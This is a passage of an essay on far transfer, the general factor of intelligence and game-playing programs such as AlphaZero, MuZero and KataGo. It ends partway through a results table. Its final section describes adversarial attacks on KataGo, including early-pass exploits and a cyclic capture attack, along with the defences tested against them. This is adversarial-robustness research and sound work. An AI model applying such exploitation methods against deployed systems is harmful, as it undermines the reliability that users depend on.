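Sala and colleagues call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition". They found that the effects of training varied no more between programmes than chance would produce, which is a reasonable answer to Barnett and Ceci's complaint about mixing different things together. But the programmes differed mainly in what people practised. All were fairly short, and the meta-analysis used only tests taken immediately afterwards, so it could not show whether the training helped people to learn something else faster a year later.

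### The case for music

A control group's activity can hide a small benefit from the training if it also improves the skill being tested. If the third class in the example had spent its extra hour on maths, chess would have looked useless even if it had helped a little.

Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, argue that something similar happened in the research on music. They reanalysed a larger meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet (2020), which covered 254 effects from 54 studies of children. The original analysis found an overall effect of 0.18, but an effect of about 0.06 in studies with active control groups, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In some of those studies, however, the control group practised the same skill that the researchers later tested. For example, researchers compared children who had learned music with children who had practised recognising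 the sounds in words, then tested both groups on that skill, which required far transfer from the music group but only near transfer from the control group.

Bigand and Tillmann removed the 21 most lopsided comparisons, and the overall effect rose to 0.21. They also removed studies that had not tested the children before the lessons, and then seven results that had an unusual influence on the average. This left an effect of 0.23 (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.33). Two other recent meta-analyses put the effect of music lessons at 0.26 and 0.28.

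Bigand and Tillmann also challenged a finding that the benefit of music training disappeared when researchers assigned children to groups at random. The finding depended on removing five influential results, although the same computer program identified nine, and on testing one possible explanation at a time. When they analysed the explanations together, as was done elsewhere in the original paper, the difference between studies with and without random assignment was no longer statistically significant.

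The complaint about unfair control groups is convincing, but the figure of 0.23 is harder to interpret because it combines active and passive control groups. Some of it could still come from excitement and expectations. Bigand and Tillmann found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of group after removing the unfair comparisons, but the number of studies was limited, so this doesn't show that the difference is zero.

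If music lessons really do have an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, that is equivalent to about three and a half IQ points, and Bigand and Tillmann reasonably point out that music is cheap and enjoyable. An effect of that size would disprove the claim that far transfer never happens, but it would not turn a good violinist into a good chemist, so it would do little to explain how anyone could excel in many fields.

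### The dispute over working memory

The argument about working memory has been more heated, partly because brain training is a multibillion-dollar industry. Gobet and Sala, among the field's strongest critics, describe several disputes. In 2015, Au and colleagues reported that one type of working-memory exercise had an effect size of 0.24 on reasoning with new problems. Critics replied that the effect vanished in studies with active control groups. Au and colleagues then questioned whether the type of control group mattered, and in 2020 reported that active and passive control groups performed much the same.

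Gobet and Sala object that this later analysis counted some studies more than once and combined near transfer with far transfer. The second objection matters because expectations seem to have little effect on near transfer. If so, combining them would hide a difference that exists only for far transfer.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an active control group. A laboratory in Padua has repeatedly found medium to large benefits in older people, including some far transfer. But its control groups often filled in questionnaires about their lives, which few people would expect to improve their thinking. When other researchers compared the same training with a demanding visual search task, they found a small near-transfer effect and no far transfer.

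In 2019, 48 researchers who study cognitive training argued that each programme is different, so lumping them together as "brain training" is unhelpful, and called for more funding. Gobet and Sala reply that results can look inconsistent by chance. They describe 30 simulated studies, all generated from a true correlation of 0.33. The correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and 11 of the 30 were not statistically significant. A reader could easily have invented reasons for these differences, although they arose only by chance.

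Some supporters of training suggest that it helps certain people even if the average effect is zero. Gobet and Sala answer that it would then have to harm others, since the gains and losses must cancel out. This is true if the average is exactly zero, but if it is 0.03, a few people could benefit a little without anyone being harmed. Neither case gives much reason to expect that general mental training could make people better at everything.

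### Years of school and weeks of training

School is a better candidate for training that improves general ability. In a 2018 meta-analysis, the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by roughly one to five points, depending on how researchers measure the effect. Some of the evidence comes from places that raised the school-leaving age, which kept children in school who would have preferred to leave. This helps rule out the explanation that clever children just stay at school longer.

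Sala and colleagues describe the effect of education on general ability as modest but fairly consistent. They argue that if years of school achieve so little, a few weeks of training can hardly achieve more. That is a good argument against brain training, but a whole childhood at school could still make a substantial difference if the gains from each year accumulate even partly. The bottom of Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's range is one IQ point per year of school, which is about the most that the confidence interval allows for the average training programme.

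Whether this counts as far transfer is debatable. Schools teach vocabulary and arithmetic, and give children a lot of practice at answering written questions. Intelligence tests involve all three. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory could therefore explain the result, since someone who has learned many things is more likely to have learned something that a new task requires. Psychologists also disagree about how much schooling improves general ability rather than particular skills.

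A broad education also does not guarantee that people will use what they have learned. Kilov cites a study in which college graduates who had taken economics courses did no better on questions about everyday economic matters than graduates who had not.

Even so, school differs from the training programmes in a way that matters for the breadth claim, because the children in both groups of a trial have already been to school. In a chess trial, ten-year-olds in both groups can already talk, read and count, and have spent years learning how objects and people behave. Researchers give one group a few weeks or months of chess lessons and test whether it becomes better at maths than the other. If the two groups score the same, the lessons added nothing useful to what the children already knew. That result doesn't show how much their maths depends on everything they learned before the trial. To measure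 that, researchers would need a control group of children who had grown up without language, stories or school.

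## If skills are narrow, why do some people learn almost everything faster?

Some people learn almost everything faster because they are better at things that help with most kinds of learning, such as reasoning and keeping information in mind. Playing the violin does little to help someone learn chemistry, but a person who learned the violin unusually quickly is more likely than most people to learn chemistry quickly too. Similarly, a machine might master both law and medicine in a short time even if learning law did nothing to help it learn medicine.

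### The general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. This is one of the most reliable findings in psychology. The table gives invented correlations between four tests. A correlation of 1 means people's scores on two tests rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no tendency to do so.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles | Memory for digits |
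|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.56 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory for digits | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1 |

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that a single number for each person, the general factor, could account for a pattern like this. A test's loading is its correlation with the general factor. In this model, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. If the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory, the correlation between vocabulary and memory is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

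Squaring a loading gives the share of the score differences that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64, 49, 49 and 36 percent, about half on average. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual figure for real intelligence tests at 40 to 60 percent.

That leaves a lot of room for individual strengths and weaknesses. People two standard deviations above average on the general factor in this example are ahead of about 98 percent of the population, but roughly one in 15 of them would still have a below-average memory for digits.

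### Why the scores rise and fall together

The simplest explanation is that all the tests depend on one underlying ability. Researchers have suggested the brain's processing speed, working memory, control of attention, and even how well people's mitochondria supply their cells with energy. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares this view to carrying several cheap thermometers from room to room, where the readings rise and fall together because temperature affects them all. But after a century of research, psychologists still do not agree on what the underlying ability is.

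The general factor might instead be more like a stock market index, which summarises how companies are doing without causing any of them to do well. Godfrey Thomson proposed a theory of this kind in 1916, and Thorndike also put it forward. Under this theory, any two tests use some of the same mental processes, so people who are good at those processes do better on both. Thorndike explained transfer in much the same way, as practice carrying over between tasks with shared elements.

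Kovacs and Conway's modern version, process overlap theory, says more about what the processes are. Many kinds of question require people to control their attention, for instance by ignoring distractions. Other processes matter only for verbal questions or only for spatial ones. No single process is necessary for every question, so on this theory there is no general ability. But poor attention does widespread damage, because strength in other areas cannot make up for it. In a simplified version of their model,

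chance of a correct answer = chance of meeting the attention demands × chance of meeting the spatial demands

Someone with a 50 percent chance of handling the attention part of a question and a 90 percent chance of handling the spatial part will answer correctly 45 percent of the time. Perfect spatial ability would raise that only to 50 percent. Raising the chance on the attention part to 90 percent would bring it to 81 percent, and better attention would help with verbal questions too. Conway and colleagues say they do not yet know exactly which attention processes matter.

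Van der Maas has a different explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities help each other to grow during childhood. A child who knows more words can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out what more new words mean. The model borrows its mathematics from ecology, where species can help each other to multiply:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ is how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much another ability, j, helps it. The first part of the equation describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its own limit, and the second adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when

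xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from the others.

These contributions can be very small. If M is 0.05, a ten-point rise in one ability directly adds only half a point to another, which a training study could easily miss. If people's limits for different abilities are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation will be just 0.10 when there are only two abilities. With sixteen abilities that all help each other by the same amount, any two will have a correlation of about 0.51. Van der Maas and colleagues also point out that their model needs only weak links, which fits the evidence that transfer is often weak.

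A table of correlations cannot always show which explanation is right. Van der Maas and colleagues showed that if all the links are equally strong, mutualism predicts exactly the same correlations as a single cause that affects every test equally. Following people over time is more informative. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who started out better at reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these results better than a single general factor. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight.

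Neither study was an experiment, so something else, such as a good school, could have caused both kinds of improvement. The psychologist Gilles Gignac also objects that the general factor is already stable at age three, when abilities have had little time to help each other. Van der Maas and Kan dispute his premise. All three explanations could be partly right.

### How much general ability helps in one field

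Chess is a good test of whether general ability matters for expertise, because anyone can play without first passing an exam. In *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill*, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) combined 19 studies of 1,779 people and found an average correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and four broad abilities: reasoning, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. A 2018 correction under the same title fixed a statistical mistake, which lowered the average to 0.22. The results for knowledge and speed were no longer statistically significant, but those for reasoning and short-term memory still were.

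A correlation of 0.22 between general ability and chess skill accounts for about 5 percent of the differences in skill. If Elo ratings have a standard deviation of 200, someone one standard deviation above average in ability would be about 44 points stronger than the average player and would score about 56 points in a hundred games against them. General ability is therefore a poor guide to who will win, but it does help, contrary to a 2007 article in which Ericsson and two colleagues denied any correlation between IQ and expert performance in chess.

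The advantage may shrink as players improve. In the original analysis, the correlation between reasoning and chess skill was 0.32 among young players and 0.11 among adults. It was also higher for players without an official ranking (0.32) than for ranked players (0.14). Ericsson's theory predicts this, since experts who recognise a position have less need to reason about it.

Another possible explanation is the narrower range of skill among ranked players than among chess players in general, which tends to reduce correlations. Height is similarly a poor guide to who is the best player in a professional basketball team, because nearly everyone is tall. The comparison by age also mixes age with ranking, since all the adults had rankings and most of the young players did not. Burgoyne and colleagues also cite research on ordinary jobs in which general ability predicted performance just as well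 among experienced workers.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people, whom researchers identified between 1972 and 1997. Sotala summarises two papers from the study that compared the highest and lowest quarters of the top 1 percent in ability. The table also includes a separate group whose level of ability is found in about one in 10,000 people.

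| | General population | Lowest quarter of the top 1% | Highest quarter of the top 1% | Top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned a doctorate | about 1% | 20% | 32% | – |
| Gained tenure at a top-50 US university | – | 0.4% | 3% | – |
| Earned a patent | 1% | 3.8% | 7.5% | 19% |

These results contradict the idea that being cleverer stops mattering once someone is clever enough. Selection could explain some of the difference in doctorates and tenure, because American universities have long used test scores in admissions. It is a less obvious explanation for patents, although a good university may help there too. The patent figures don't measure how good the inventions were.

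The study counts mildly against the margin claim, that the best people are already close to the ceiling in many important tasks. The people at one in 10,000 did better than the others, which they should not have done if extra ability stopped being useful just above the top 1 percent. But on a normal curve, the distance from one in 100 to one in 10,000 is only about 1.4 standard deviations, so we cannot infer from the study what happens much further up.

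### Being skilled and being quick to learn

Studies of far transfer measure how much lessons in one subject improve performance in an unrelated one, whereas studies of the general factor compare people who differ in ability. Research can therefore find that chess lessons do nothing for maths and also that children who learn chess quickly usually learn maths quickly too.

A crude formula makes the difference clearer:

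skill in a field = learning speed × hours of practice in that field

Suppose Tom needs 1,000 hours to become a decent chess player and another 1,000 to become a decent bookkeeper, while Maria needs 500 hours for each. Having played chess doesn't help either of them learn bookkeeping faster, so there is no transfer, but Maria still learns both skills twice as fast as Tom.

The same formula shows how a fast learner could become an expert in many fields without any transfer. Forty years of full-time work is about 80,000 hours, which is enough to master eight fields if each takes 10,000. Someone who learned ten times as fast could master eighty, if they could remember it all. This weakens the breadth and pace claims, because a machine that had to learn every field from scratch wouldn't necessarily be slow or run out of time. It doesn't affect the margin claim, because a fast learner only reaches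 the ceiling sooner.

People can do little to increase their own learning speed, but developers can change how a machine learns. Sotala takes child prodigies as evidence that it is possible to learn more from the same amount of experience than most people do. Prodigies perform as well as adult professionals before adolescence, despite far less time to practise. They tend to have high IQs, exceptional working memories and unusual attention to detail. Sotala thinks developers could improve on whatever plays the same roles in a machine. He expects the gains to diminish sharply at some point, but sees no obvious reason why that would happen at the human level.

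AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, makes a similar argument about driving. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because mistakes on the road are so dangerous. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours. If so, driving does not require decades of practice, and self-driving cars were probably held back by poor sample efficiency, meaning that they improved little from each example.

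The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move. It also shows that skill and learning speed are not entirely separate, since some of what people learn makes them better at learning. Reading is an obvious example, and mutualism predicts others. The formula treats learning speed as fixed, which is reasonable for a few weeks of chess lessons but much less so for a whole childhood.

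### From differences among people to machines

None of this shows that anyone can build a machine that learns everything quickly. The general factor describes how people differ from one another, and a machine may have an entirely different pattern of strengths. Among people, good sprinters are often good at the long jump, because powerful legs help with both. A car is faster than any sprinter but can't jump at all. We have to test AI systems themselves to learn whether those that do well on one benchmark also do well on others.

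An IQ score is also a comparison with other people, not an amount of intelligence that somebody could double. A score of 130 means two standard deviations above average, and there is no population from which to work out what a score of 1,000 would mean.

The way to improve a machine's abilities may also depend on what explains the general factor. If one property of the brain causes it, then finding and improving the equivalent in a machine might make the machine better at everything. If the factor only summarizes many separate abilities, as a stock market index summarizes many share prices, developers would have to work on many abilities or find the bottlenecks. If mutualism is right, improving one ability would help the others a little, which might save some of that work.

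Research on human ability therefore gives a reason to think that a fast, broad learner is possible, but little reason to predict one. If differences among people are weak evidence about machines, so is the sceptics' evidence that chess lessons fail to improve children's maths.

### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

Some critics think it makes no sense to ask whether a machine is more intelligent than people. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, so there is no single scale that runs from insects up through people to AI. He asks readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but few people would say this makes squirrels more intelligent than humans overall.

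Narayanan and Kapoor make a related objection, which AI Futures Project quotes. They think intelligence is poorly defined, especially for comparisons between species, and can't be measured on one scale. They prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment.

The AI Futures Project's favourite reply is a parody published on April Fools' Day. In *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) pretend to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. They argue that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because largeness might mean height, weight, volume or something more complicated. They add that any future machine will surely be larger than people in some ways and smaller in others. In a footnote, they concede that some systems, such as lamp posts, already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

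The AI Futures Project adds that intelligence, like size, can be clearly compared in some cases even if not in others. A jumbo jet is certainly larger than a person, though it may be hard to decide whether a very long, thin snake is. Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew, though there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Einstein.

The parody effectively rebuts the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A jumbo jet is longer, taller, wider and heavier than a person, so we can call it larger without deciding how many centimetres of height are worth a kilogram of weight. Likewise, a machine that did better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task would be superhuman in a clear sense, even if nobody could give it an IQ. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only this kind of task-by-task comparison.

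But the parody does not show that such a machine is possible. Anything long, wide and tall must take up a lot of space, but a good chess player need not be a good nurse. Stockfish far exceeds people at chess alone, much as a lamp post exceeds them only in height, and the existence of lamp posts would not have given anyone reason to expect jumbo jets.

Kelly also predicts that machines will surpass people in many respects but that "no one entity will do all we do better". This breadth claim could be true whatever one thinks about scales. Kelly supports it by pointing out that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. That is weak evidence about AI, because few people have had a reason to build one machine that does everything. A factory that needs to lift crates and cut steel can buy a crane and a saw.

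Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion to think about power is useful for judging risk. A machine that was far better than people at persuasion and at breaking into computers could be dangerous even if it were bad at other tasks.

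## What have game-playing programs shown about breadth and ceilings?

Game-playing programs have shown that one learning method can master several very different games, and that it is possible to play chess and Go much better than the best humans do. They are weaker evidence that one system could be best at everything, because the strongest programs have usually played a single game. Some of these programs also have weaknesses simple enough for a beginner to understand.

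### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its engineers drew on centuries of human chess knowledge to give it a formula for judging positions, and the computer then searched enormous numbers of possible continuations. Little of that work would have helped build a program to play Go.

Later programs relied less on human knowledge. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after studying positions from tens of thousands of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, studied no human games. It learned by playing against itself, and won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

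DeepMind then turned this into a more general method, AlphaZero. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied it to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides. AlphaZero was given only the rules and began with random moves. It took four hours of training to overtake Stockfish, less than two to overtake the champion shogi program Elmo, and eight to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee.

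The method is called self-play, and it works like this:

1. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
2. The program explores what might happen next. It concentrates on moves that look promising to the network and on moves it has not yet tried much.
3. It plays a move that it explored a lot, then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends.
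4. It adjusts the network to bring the predicted result closer to the real one, and the move probabilities closer to the choices that the search arrived at.
5. The adjusted network plays more games against itself.

The adjustment in step 4 makes this quantity smaller:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

The actual result is z, and the predicted result is v. For each move, p is the probability the network gave it, and π is the share of the search that went to it. (Silver and colleagues also include a small penalty to keep the network's internal numbers from growing too large.) Suppose the network predicted 0.2 and the program won, so z is 1. The first part of the error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. With a prediction of 0.9, it would have been only 0.01. If the network gave a move a probability of 10 percent and 70 percent of the search went to that move, raising the probability reduces the second part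 of the error.

Searching usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network then learns to guess those moves immediately, so the next search starts from better guesses. Chess masters seem to improve in a similar way, by considering better moves rather than more of them. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second when it beat Stockfish, which examined 70 million. Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength, which is close to what Ericsson recommended for human practice.

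MuZero, which followed in 2019, did not even need the rules. As Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, AlphaZero used a perfect simulator of the game to work out where each move would lead. MuZero learned a substitute that predicted only what it needed for planning, namely good moves, the likely winner and any points scored on the way. It received the legal moves for the current position, but not for the future positions it was exploring. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go.

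MuZero also learned 57 Atari video games, and its median score was about 20 times that of human testers. The testers were not the world's best players, so this is not quite evidence of superhuman play.

### One method, several networks

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. The copies used the same design and almost the same settings, but the one trained on chess learned nothing about Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show "that it is possible to be general *and* strong". That is true of the method, but each trained network was as specialised as Deep Blue.

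AlphaZero is evidence against the pace claim, at least in games. It had to learn each game from scratch, but it needed less than a day. Like Maria, who learned chess and bookkeeping separately but quickly, it did not need transfer. However, DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games, and a computer can play board games far faster than it can test medical treatments.

The separate networks are weaker evidence for the breadth claim than they seem, because nobody at DeepMind was trying to combine them. Researchers who have tried to train one network on several games have had some success. Quanta Magazine mentions IMPALA, a DeepMind system that learned 57 Atari games and 30 three-dimensional levels. Practice at one game seemed to help it with others.

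A later experiment came closer to expert play. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained one network on four games: chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, which is chess with the back-row pieces shuffled. With extra search, the network reached grandmaster level at chess but remained well behind Stockfish at full strength. Stockfish and other single-game programs had scored the positions in its training data. The experiment therefore shows that one network can play several games at a high level, but not that it could have learned to do so without those programs.

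Schultz and colleagues also compared their network with an earlier one by Ruoss and colleagues, and the result looks a lot like near transfer. At ordinary chess the two were only three rating points apart. At Chess960 the new network was 70 points stronger, perhaps because it had trained on Chess960 and the older one had not. But the older network beat a weakened version of Stockfish at Chess960, so most of its skill must have carried over. Human players' skill would probably carry over in a similar way, since shuffling the back row spoils their knowledge of openings but leaves many familiar patterns intact.

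### Could AlphaZero become a general agent?

A separate argument about AlphaZero's breadth concerns its desires, if it has any. Jebari and Lundborg (2019) argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that a specialised program cannot turn itself into a general agent, one that acts in many kinds of situation.

Jebari and Lundborg start from a standard philosophical theory that action requires both beliefs and desires. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations, and a better map does not give a traveller a destination. They call a desire productive if it can guide behaviour in many different situations. A hungry rabbit that notices a salad, for example, acquires a new desire to eat it. On their account, AlphaZero's desire to arrange chess pieces in a winning position can lead only to other desires about chess pieces. If it had the more productive desire to win chess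 matches, it might try to persuade people to play against it.

The next premise is that new desires come either from existing ones or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. An unproductive desire cannot generate a more productive one. AlphaZero could therefore keep improving at chess without ever wanting to do anything else, and general agency will not suddenly appear in a specialised program as it gets cleverer.

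The AI researcher Richard Ngo disagrees, partly over terminology. He thinks it is misleading to say that simple machines have unproductive desires, because by the same reasoning a rock could desire to behave like a rock. His more serious objection is that the argument leaves out training. A program can acquire a new goal by working out that it would serve an old one, but training can also give it a goal by changing the program itself. A new network has no desires, but by the end of training it behaves as if it wanted to win. Ngo argues that if training can produce a first desire, then training in a sufficiently complex environment might also produce general agency.

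Jebari and Lundborg could answer that training is an outside influence, which their argument allows. They would then be right that more chess practice will not give AlphaZero an interest in anything else, but their argument would do little to limit what developers might create by training a different system on something broader. They themselves accept that people could build a general agent on purpose.

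The breadth claim is about ability, so neither side's argument settles it. A system might answer questions in every field better than any expert without wanting to do anything between questions.

### How far ahead the programs are

The Elo system turns the difference between two ratings into a prediction. If player A is rated D points above player B, then

A's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

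where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 0.5 each. The ratings that Lee gave in Understanding AI put Stockfish 706 points ahead of Carlsen, so

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−1.765)) = 1 ÷ 1.017 ≈ 0.98

or about 98 points from a hundred games.

The figure of 98 is less exact than it looks. Elo ratings depend on results between players, and people mostly play people while engines mostly play engines. If the organisers of the engine list added 300 points to every rating, the predicted results of games between engines would not change, but Stockfish's apparent lead over Carlsen would grow from 706 to 1,006. Without plenty of serious games between people and engines, nobody can say exactly how the two scales compare.

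For example, Schultz and colleagues built a program whose best version had an estimated rating of 3209, 370 points above Carlsen's, yet they describe it only as grandmaster level. They fitted its rating to a list of engines playing fast chess, and they warn that the estimate is inaccurate because their program could not play at that speed. This doesn't put Stockfish's superiority in doubt, because even if the true gap were only 400 points, Stockfish would still be expected to score 91 points out of 100.

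### Draws and solved games

Draws make it harder to tell how much better one strong player is than another. Turning the Elo formula round gives the rating lead that a match result implies:

lead = 400 × log₁₀(share of points won ÷ share of points lost)

The table applies this to the hundred-game matches that AlphaZero played at the end of its training.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score | Implied lead |
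|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64% | 100 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 91% | 402 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 | 60% | 70 |

AlphaZero lost no games in chess and eight in shogi, yet its rating lead in chess was only a quarter of its lead in shogi. Silver and colleagues point out that strong chess players often draw, which makes rating gaps smaller.

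The effect should be strongest near perfect play. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. If so, an engine that could draw nine games out of ten against a perfect player would score at least 45 percent, a rating gap of no more than 35 points. A small gap between the two best engines may therefore mean that both are close to the ceiling. It could also mean that they share weaknesses that neither can exploit.

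The ceiling in checkers is known. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and their program Chinook can no longer lose. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, was not far below that ceiling. He was champion for much of the second half of the twentieth century and lost fewer than ten games in more than forty years. Even a perfect program would draw many games against him, so the margin claim is roughly true of checkers.

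Nobody has solved chess, which has around 10^47 possible positions, but the results against engines show that its best human players are much further from the ceiling than Tinsley was at checkers. Human players were still at least partly on the right track, since AlphaZero independently discovered all twelve of the most popular human openings and played them often during its training. The engines' advantage seems to come more from playing accurately than from finding something people had missed.

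### What more computation buys

Extra thinking time improves a program's play, but each improvement costs more than the last. Schultz and colleagues varied how many continuations their program simulated before each move:

| Simulations per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

Twenty times as much search added 221 Elo points, or about 50 for each doubling. By the Elo formula, the version that searched most would score about 78 percent against the version that searched least. Human practice follows a similar pattern.

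More search does not always improve play. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to play Go with about a tenth of a second of search per move, and its play kept improving as they raised the limit to ten seconds. In Atari games, it stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move. The researchers suspect that MuZero predicted what would happen next less accurately in Atari than in Go, and searching further ahead helps little when the predictions are wrong. If so, the limit came from what MuZero had learned, and the games may have allowed much higher scores.

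### Giving the humans a head start

Another way to measure the gap is by how large a handicap a person needs to win. In July 2026 the top Go professional, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, played three games against KataGo, the strongest Go program available for anyone to download. Shin began each game with two extra stones on the board. An article in the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), valued this handicap at about 17 points.

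Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, he chose an opening with a long, well-known sequence of moves, which settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. He won the third game by 11.5 points, as 천 reported in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (2026).

Three games is a small sample, and the conditions favoured Shin in other ways. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Even so, the match suggests that the difference between the best human and the best program is about 17 points on a board with 361 places to put a stone. Go players used to say that a top professional would need a three-stone handicap against God, and a two-stone handicap against KataGo fits that fairly well.

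Yet without a handicap, professionals have little hope. Lee Sedol won one game out of five against AlphaGo in 2016, and the Chinese champion Ke Jie lost all three of his a year later. Both faced programs that were probably much weaker than today's KataGo. Whether the machines' margin is small therefore depends on how we measure it. A runner can beat her rival in every race by only a tenth of a second. Anyone who claims the margin is small needs to say whether they mean the quality of the work or who comes first.

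Some people expect a larger handicap to make a chess engine easy for a grandmaster to beat. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman has estimated that an extra pawn is worth about 200 rating points. A queen is worth about ten pawns, so by that estimate an engine rated 3500 should play like someone rated 1500 if it starts without one. A grandmaster rated 2500 would then win almost every game.

This arithmetic works fairly well for small handicaps. It predicts that an engine two pawns down would play at about 3100, still above any human, and in 2020 the engine Komodo did beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura from two pawns down, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*. It works less well when the engine starts without a queen. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, have trained versions to play without a knight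 or a queen. The knight version has beaten grandmasters in fast games. The queen version has also won some fast games against them, although a player rated 1500 would hardly ever beat a grandmaster.

An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will find the best replies. When it is a queen down, it rates every move as losing, so it has little basis for choosing between them. A version trained for games at this handicap can learn to avoid exchanging pieces and to keep the position complicated, which gives a hurried opponent more chances to make mistakes. A grandmaster with plenty of time should still win easily with an extra queen. Superhuman skill therefore does not guarantee victory from a bad enough position, but the position has to be worse than the arithmetic suggests.

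### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Shin beat KataGo by playing Go extremely well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found that bad players can also beat it, without any handicap. They trained programs solely to defeat a frozen copy of KataGo. The programs could also use KataGo's network to predict its moves.

The first attacker exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the attacker took only 0.13 percent as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it could not pass early, and trained a second attacker.

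The second attacker used a method called a cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not respond until it is too late to prevent the capture. This attacker won all 1,048 of its test games against KataGo without search. It won 96 percent when KataGo explored about 4,000 continuations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. Even at ten million continuations per move, the attacker won 72 percent.

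The attackers otherwise play Go so badly that amateurs can beat them. People can learn the cyclic attack and use it against KataGo without help from a computer. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack also works on at least five other strong Go programs.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and others. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. Each defence worked well against the old attacks, so Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers. The table shows how often the attackers won. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

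| Version of KataGo | Continuations explored per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, unable to pass early | 4,096 | 96% |
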